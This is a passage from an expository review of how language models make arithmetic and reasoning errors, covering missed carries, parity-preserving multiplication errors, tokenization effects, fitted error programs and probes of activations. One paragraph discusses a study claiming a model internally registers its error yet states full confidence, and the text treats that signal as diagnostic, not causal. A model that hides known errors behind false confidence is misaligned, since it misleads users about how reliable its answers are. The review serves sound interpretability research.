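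Baeumel and colleagues' results for three-digit sums offer a rough check. One of their cases has 100 sums in which the tens digits add up to less than 9 and the units carry. If they chose the digits at random, the tens digits added up to exactly 8 in about 20 of these. Mistral missed 29% of the sums whose tens digits add up to 9 with no carry from the units, so an equally noisy comparison should have missed about six of the 20, but Mistral missed none. Gemma should have missed about three and missed at most one. This favours the lookahead rule over the simplest noisy comparison, at least for two small models on short sums.

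A subtler kind of noise would be harder to rule out. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model estimates, on a continuous scale, how close the digits on the right come to producing a carry, a quantity they call the *carry potential*. To write the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the model needs the carry from the tens. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry, 1. A slight error in the model's estimate would not change that carry, but if the true value were 1.98, a slight error could easily raise the estimate to 2 and make the carry wrong.

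They tested this with Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so that earlier errors could not cause later ones. At the fifth digit, which they studied most closely, 93% of the errors were off by one. The error rate was high when the carry potential was near a whole number and low halfway between. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. The fitted standard deviation rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. The model ran at temperature 0, so the same input always produces the same noise, as in Raju and Netrapalli's model.

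These results do not rule out short lookahead. With three numbers, the lookahead rule leaves the carry uncertain when the next column's digits add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, and those columns also have carry potentials near 1 or 2. The digit-sum test would help here too, but the expected result depends on the amount of noise. In sums of two numbers, noise of 0.05 would cause errors in about 28% of columns whose digits add up to 9 and in about 12% of the other close carries, so about 73% of close-carry errors would be at a digit sum of 9. With noise of 0.01, that share would be 94%, which is hard to distinguish from the 100% expected under lookahead.

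In that case, an observer could look one column further to the right. If the next column's digits add up to 9 and those of the column after it add up to 4, the carry potential is about 0.95, and noise of 0.01 would almost never push it past 1. If both columns add up to 9, the potential is within 0.01 of 1, and noise should cause errors 16% to 50% of the time. A model that looks only one column ahead should do equally badly in both cases.

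Models may also react to digits that merely look as if they will carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a model on specially built sums. Accuracy was 96.8% to 100% on sums with a carry through every column, and 65.6% to 73.8% on sums whose digits suggest carries without forming a long chain. If each carry had an independent chance of failing, the long chains should have been the hardest. They may instead have been easier because the problems built to contain them are less varied.

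### Wrong digits that are still odd or even

The noisy-carry explanation does not extend easily to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from single-digit numbers to three-digit by four-digit numbers, and let them write only the answer. For Qwen3.5-2B, the curve that fits Wen and colleagues' addition results predicted the error rates worse than a flat line did.

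Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity (odd or even) as the right digit, so random wrong digits would match its parity about 44% of the time. Of the 3,542 wrong digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote in the tens place, 92.7% matched. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands places, most errors were off by one instead, which may come from carries.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B was more accurate (60.8% against 56.4%), but only 69.5% of its wrong tens digits matched. The Llama and Gemma models were at chance, perhaps because they got too few products right for any pattern to appear.

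Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself, which would fit the clock-like representations that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. A partial calculation could produce the same result. The parity of a product's tens digit depends only on the remainders of the two factors after division by 20. For 47 × 36, the remainders are 7 and 16, and their product, 112, leaves a remainder of 12, so the tens digit must be odd, as it is in 1,692. A model that had learned this much and guessed the rest would write wrong tens digits that almost always have the correct parity. These errors would come from an incomplete procedure rather than from noise in a complete one, but the wrong digits alone are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

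### The fourth digit

In an older study, *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to add pairs of seven- to nine-digit numbers at temperature 0. When the correct sum was longer than both numbers, the model was right only 8.25% of the time. Whenever it wrote a wrong answer of the right length, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong, though the error had no fixed value. The number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy on the other sums.

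Tokenization explains why the errors fall on the fourth digit, where the second token begins. GPT-3.5 splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and writes the answer 11831536 as 118, 315 and 36. When the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, its tokens no longer line up with theirs. Using commas to group the digits from the right raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% on a mixed set of sums, though the effect was weaker in GPT-4.

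Singh and Strouse took the errors' fixed position as evidence that the model uses an underlying algorithm rather than vague matching to similar sums. The wrong digits are weaker evidence for this. They tended slightly to be off by one but were otherwise scattered, whereas a wrong rule in the ordinary sense should determine what the model writes. The fixed position shows that the failure comes from how the model reads the numbers, but not whether the model adds by a general procedure or by many partial rules that depend on aligned groups.

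Nearly all the errors outside this pattern were off by one in the last digit of a token. That digit receives the carry from the next group, which the model has not yet written, so these errors look like early examples of missed carries.

### Programs fitted to errors

Finding a rule behind each wrong answer by hand is slow, as it was for the psychologists who compiled lists of subtraction bugs. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, automated the search. They worked with ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the method works as follows:

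1. It starts from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. A language model sees the program and the wrong answer, and proposes changes to a few lines that might produce that answer.
3. A computer runs each changed program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer, with a tolerance of two cells on larger grids.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer comes from a program that makes the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

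The changed programs reproduced 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. Those that matched an attempt differed from the correct program by about three edits on average and were usually simpler. People most often seemed to apply the right operation to the wrong feature, as in the puzzle with the red shape. LeGris and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the latter at three levels of reasoning effort.

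| Model and reasoning effort | Puzzle accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 25% | 62.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 51% | 59.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 72% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51.5% |

These figures do not give the share of all errors that come from wrong rules. Before the search, LeGris and colleagues removed copied and blank grids, as well as near misses with only one or two wrong cells, which they attributed to misplaced clicks in the human data. The removed grids made up 15.6% of people's distinct wrong grids, and near misses alone about 4.5%. The study therefore excludes the errors that most resemble slips. The answers that the search could not reproduce may also come from wrong rules, because the method only replaces lines and so has trouble representing rules that add steps to the correct one.

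The search also fits a rule to each answer after the fact, so the more rules it can choose from, the more likely it is to find a match by chance. The researchers counted about 42,000 possible single edits per puzzle, which gives roughly 12 trillion combinations of three. A three-by-three grid with ten colours has only a billion possible answers, so a matching program with three edits is weak evidence there. A ten-by-ten grid has 10^100 possible answers, so an exact match is much harder to dismiss as chance. A stronger test would be to run the fitted program on a second grid for the same puzzle and compare its output with the same person's answer, much like VanLehn's matching problems.

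Even an exact match may not identify the rule. The method found two or more different programs for half of the wrong grids it could reproduce. LeGris and colleagues also planted 148 known errors and ran the whole method on them. When it could make up to three edits, it found a matching program for 147 of the errors but put only 76.4% of the 148 in the right category. Some misclassifications came from the language model that sorted the programs into categories. Most of the others occurred because the method had found a different program that produced the same wrong grid.

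## What measurements inside the network add

Different rules can produce the same wrong answer, in subtraction as well as in coloured grids. Smaller-from-larger and Borrow-No-Decrement both give 55 for 73 − 28, but only the second involves borrowing. If the solver is a network whose activations are available, a researcher can check whether it represented a borrow while computing 55.

### What a probe can show

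Researchers usually make this check with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one quantity from a network's activations. To check for borrowing, they would run the network on thousands of subtractions, store the activations at one layer, and label each problem by whether it needs a borrow. The probe learns a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high when the problem needs a borrow, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new problems.

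On problems that the network gets wrong, the four sources of error predict different readings.

| Source of error | Expected readings |
|---|---|
| Slip | Correct values up to the failing step, then a wrong one that no rule predicts |
| Faulty part | Correct values up to the failing step, then the same wrong one whenever those inputs occur |
| Procedural bug | The wrong rule's values wherever the rule applies |
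| Heuristic ensemble | Partial facts about the answer, such as its range or last digit, and perhaps no intermediate steps |

A single reading can therefore separate a slip from a bug, but not a slip from a faulty part.

A probe can mislead in three ways. First, it may compute the quantity itself instead of finding it in the network. A classifier that receives the first digits of two numbers can learn the first digit of most sums, even if the network never adds. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives this reason for using linear ones. Second, a high score may reflect unbalanced data. In one test discussed below, a probe that always answered "no" would have been right 92% of the time. Third, the network may not use a value that a probe can read. To check, a researcher has to change the activations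 and see whether the answer changes.

### Planted errors in a network that can add

*Reason to Rote* deliberately trained small networks on some wrong answers, so the cause of their errors was known. The training data contained 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had a random answer that was wrong in every digit. Early in training, the networks answered nearly all the mislabelled sums correctly, although they had never seen the correct answers. They memorised the wrong answers only later.

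The researchers then tracked the first digit of the answer from layer to layer. A trained probe might have learned to do the addition itself, so they instead applied the network's own final step, which turns activations into token scores, to the earlier layers. At the second-to-last layer, this gave the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%, which is close to chance. At the last layer, it gave the memorised digit almost every time.

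The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the planted answer was 6108. One neuron is active when the result lies between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. After the network memorised 6108, this neuron's activation for the sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its pattern on other sums stayed much the same. Restoring the earlier activations of neurons in the higher layers removed the memorised answers, and the network could still add.

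Judged by the network's outputs alone, these errors look like slips in most ways. They are scattered over the inputs, the affected sums have nothing in common, and no rule predicts the wrong values. But each error recurs every time the network is given that sum, and it comes from a faulty part that affects only that sum. The correct value can often be read inside the network just before the output, so a correct intermediate value on a failed problem does not show that the error was a slip.

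The general method also keeps running because memorised answers partly depend on it. In a second task, the networks answered questions such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on. They could have memorised the planted answers without identifying the mentor. But removing the information about the mentor from the activations made the memorised answers less likely too, though the effect was smaller than on correct answers.

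### A value that the network holds but does not use

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, study failures they call *procedural hallucinations*, in which a model gives a wrong answer although its prompt determines the right one. In their opening example, a model counts the r's in "strawberry" by listing letters and keeping a running count. When the list grows to 20 letters, the model answers 6. Twenty letters spell the word twice, so 6 is the correct count for the list but not for the word.

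Their main experiments use simpler prompts. A prompt assigns one word, such as "apple", to a first key and another, such as "banana", to a second, then asks for the first key's word. Filler text follows each assignment, and the filler repeats the competing word 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. In about two-thirds of its errors, it gave another word from a list of about 50 candidates. On those errors, a linear probe at the last layer identified the right word 74% of the time.

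Karim and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy with the 2% expected from guessing among 50 words. That baseline is too low, because the prompt assigns only two words. If the network had kept both words but lost track of which key each belonged to, a probe could still be right about half the time. The probe's 74% accuracy is above that level, but it fell to 39% with 512 tokens of filler. In a second task, where one key receives several words in turn and the question asks for the first, the corresponding accuracies were 35% and 12%. Only the 74% result is good evidence that the network held the right pairing.

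Two further tests intervened on the models. In the first, Karim and colleagues ran models on pairs of prompts that had the same key words in the same positions, but one prompt had random filler and the other had filler full of the competing word. Copying the output of one late attention layer from the successful run into the failing one restored at most 18% of the right word's lead over its competitor in a Qwen model, 23% in a Llama model and 36% in a Gemma model, so no single layer accounts for the failure.

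In the second test, the researchers restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can therefore do the task when the assignment is close to the question. The result is weak evidence about what the network held before, because the restatement supplies the answer again. Karim and colleagues also designed controls that restate an irrelevant or a wrong assignment, but they report results only for the correct one.

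The probe locates the failure in the last stage, where the model doesn't use a value it has available. Whether this is a slip or a bug depends on how predictable it is. With this filler, the model's accuracy on the first task fell from 99.9% at 128 tokens to almost zero at 512. Independent errors cannot explain this fall, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time over 128 tokens would still be right about 99.6% of the time over 512. At 512 tokens, an observer can predict that the model will fail and that it will usually name another candidate word. Karim and colleagues attribute many of these errors to a preference for recent words. "Give the most recent word" is a wrong rule, so these failures are closer to a procedural bug than to a slip. At 256 tokens, where some prompts succeed and others fail, the errors may instead come from near-ties between the two words.

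These tasks only require the model to copy a word from the prompt, so they do not test whether it uses a value it has calculated. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) comes closer to such a test by decoding what models compute while they write filler tokens instead of reasoning. In one task, a model has to recall two numbers and add them. On failed trials, both numbers could be decoded but the sum was missing. This result is consistent with a slip in the addition, but also with a network that had never learned to add recalled numbers.

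### Mistakes in a plan that the model has not written

Sometimes the internal state is wrong before the model writes anything. An early demonstration was *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which trained small networks from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Each problem describes how quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, depend on one another. The sentences come in random order, and the question asks for one quantity. All calculations use remainders after division by 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The worked solutions used in training calculate only the quantities needed for the answer. A 12-layer network trained on problems with up to 21 operations solved 99.5% of new problems with 21 operations and 84% of those with 32.

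To probe for facts about a particular quantity, Ye and colleagues cut off the text at some point and added the quantity's name. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen network, together with a small adjustment to its input layer. Control probes, trained the same way on a network with random weights, did much worse. By the end of the question, a probe could identify with high accuracy which quantities the solution would need, so the networks had worked out which quantities to compute before they wrote the first step.

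Correct solutions occasionally contained an unnecessary step, more often when the researchers generated a problem and then changed its question. Before the network wrote anything, the probe had already classified between a half and five-sixths of the quantities in these steps as needed, depending on the set of problems. Over all quantities in the same problems, it was wrong 2% to 10% of the time. This evidence that some mistakes are visible in advance concerns unnecessary steps in otherwise correct solutions.

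Ye and colleagues examined the first wrong step in each wrong solution, which usually calculated a quantity before its inputs were available. They probed the network during the solution, at the end of each sentence it wrote. In 39% to 60% of cases, the probe wrongly indicated that the quantity was both needed and ready to calculate. Across all quantities, this error rate is at most about 2%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes are "systematic" and do not come merely from the random choice of tokens. The results support this for roughly half of the wrong steps. In the other half, the probe's reading was correct but the network still took the wrong step. "Systematic" here means only that the error was already present in the activations, and an imprecise weight could cause that as easily as a wrong rule.

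Another of their findings suggests how to tell these apart. The network seems to work backwards from the question, layer by layer, to find the quantities it needs, and only its deeper layers correctly classify quantities that are many links away. If the misjudged quantities were mostly the distant ones, the errors would come from a procedure that needs more layers than the network has, and an observer could predict them from the problem alone.

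### Errors near the boundary between two digits

When a network adds numbers, the likely places for errors are easier to identify, because most errors occur where the digits to the right almost produce a carry or only just produce one. Wen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the activations of Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. For each of several quantities, they trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the fifth digit of the answer, using a balanced set of examples.

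| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column's sum, without the carry | 98.6% |
| Carry from the right | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Whether the model's digit is right | 82.4% |

The activations form ten clusters on a two-dimensional map, one for each digit the model writes. Within each cluster, the points separate by the incoming carry. Most wrong answers lie in the sparse regions between neighbouring clusters.

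Wen and colleagues could not directly observe the carry the model used, so they inferred it. They assumed that the model adds the digits in the column correctly, so a digit that is 1 too low means a missed carry and a digit that is 1 too high means an invented one. To check the assumption, they trained a probe to read the full column sum from an equal mix of right and wrong answers, and it was correct 89% of the time.

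Another of their experiments casts more doubt on the assumption. They tried to repair wrong digits by combining the column sum read by a probe with the true carry, and this corrected 69% of them. Because the carry is always right, the method repairs a wrong digit exactly when the probe reads the column sum correctly, so the probe misread the column sum on about three wrong digits in ten. Some of these errors may come from the column sum rather than the carry. An off-by-one digit could come from either, because a column sum that is off by one has the same effect as a wrong carry.

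The carry probe also does not show that the network looks more than one column ahead. When three numbers are added, the digits in the next column usually determine the carry. A solver who saw only that column and chose the more likely carry in doubtful cases would be right about 96% of the time on problems with balanced carries. The probe's accuracy of 96.8% is barely higher, so it is consistent with either a noisy estimate of the whole carry or a short lookahead.

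Wen and colleagues also pushed the activations directly along the line from the cluster for a written 4 to the cluster for a written 5. Two wrong answers flipped to the right digit after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3, while two correct answers changed only after pushes of about 0.5. This fits the claim that errors lie close to a boundary, but the test covered only four cases. At the last layer, moving towards the cluster for 5 raises the score of 5 almost by construction, so the test does not show that a carry estimate caused the errors.

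This account does not fit the errors for which a probe could not recover the column sum. Wen and colleagues found these scattered over distant parts of the map instead of between neighbouring clusters, and treat them as a distinct kind of failure. Misaligned answers in Bie and colleagues' study suggest that larger models sometimes fetch digits from the wrong column. Doing so would produce scattered errors like these, but slips in the column addition would look similar.

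The boundary errors may also decrease with training. Wen and colleagues examined networks trained only to add. One that had not finished training showed the same concentration of errors near whole-number carry potentials, while a fully trained one had more clearly separated clusters. That suggests a procedure that becomes more precise with training, though more training could equally add missing rules to an incomplete set.

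### Probes that predict errors

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained simple probes that could read from a model's activations both the answer it was going to give and the correct answer. The probes could also predict errors, and they still worked when the model wrote out its reasoning. They leave open whether the approach works for multiplication and division, or for reasoning in free-form text.

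Predicting an error is easier than explaining it. A probe may predict failure from a problem's difficulty, such as its length or the number of doubtful carries, without detecting any trace of the correct answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) guards against this by removing the influence of length, difficulty, problem source and answer format from a probe's score before measuring how well the score detects errors.

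*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes a stronger claim from one case, that the model knows it is wrong and does not say so. A small Qwen model used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week, answered 7,800 instead of 1,820, and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. A probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93. But the probe shows only that wrong solutions differ, on average, from correct ones inside the network. On science questions, a probe trained on mathematics gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one 54–55% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 63–69% for a probe trained on those questions. A general awareness of error should carry over better than that, and the paper's subtitle calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal".

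Attempts to repair errors are another reason for caution. Wen and colleagues tested a method from Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's study, in which a program prompts the model to redo a step whenever a probe signals an error. It corrected 0.08% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B and 18% in a small Gemma model. Wen and colleagues' own method, which checks the column sum and the carry against each other, corrected 30–44% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B but also changed 2–6% of the correct ones.

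Results look more impressive when researchers have many chances to succeed. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied activations from a written-out solution into a run where the model answered directly. For nearly every problem, at least one copy produced the right answer, even when the written solution had been wrong. But most individual copies fail. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports average success rates of 17% for a Llama model and 28% for a Qwen model. With dozens of positions to try, one success per problem is not surprising. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random ones of the same size, 21% of the copies still worked. The real activations clearly carry information about the answer, but this does not show that the failed solution had reached it.

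### Noise and small rules look alike inside too

The noise view predicts errors near a boundary, but the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe would also produce errors there, because the model is most likely to go wrong when their total support for two answers is nearly equal. An activation halfway between the clusters for 4 and 5 could therefore come from one imprecise estimate or from a few hundred neurons that together support both answers almost equally.

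The two accounts are harder to separate when the rules are smaller and there are more of them. If thousands of partial rules each contribute a little, and each is slightly wrong on different inputs, their combined error will tend towards a bell curve, the distribution that the noise models assume. A probe that reads only the sum of these contributions cannot recover what each rule contributed.

Switching off individual neurons could help tell the two kinds of error apart. If a wrong answer came from particular rules, removing the few neurons that promote it should correct it, along with other errors on inputs to which those rules apply. If it came from imprecision spread over the whole network, removing a small group of neurons should not have that effect. The failed problems and the neurons have to be chosen in advance, because a search through thousands of neurons after the fact will probably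 find a few whose removal happens to correct an error where the right answer scored almost as high as the wrong one.

The differences between a correct network and an altered copy of it need not be random. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that a real model resembles an ideal network with slightly wrong parameters. The networks in *Reason to Rote* nearly fit that description, because the early version adds correctly and the final version differs from it by small shifts in activation. But the network learned every shift in training to reproduce a particular wrong answer. *Reason to Rote* could show this because it compared a saved copy of the early version with the final one, neuron by neuron.
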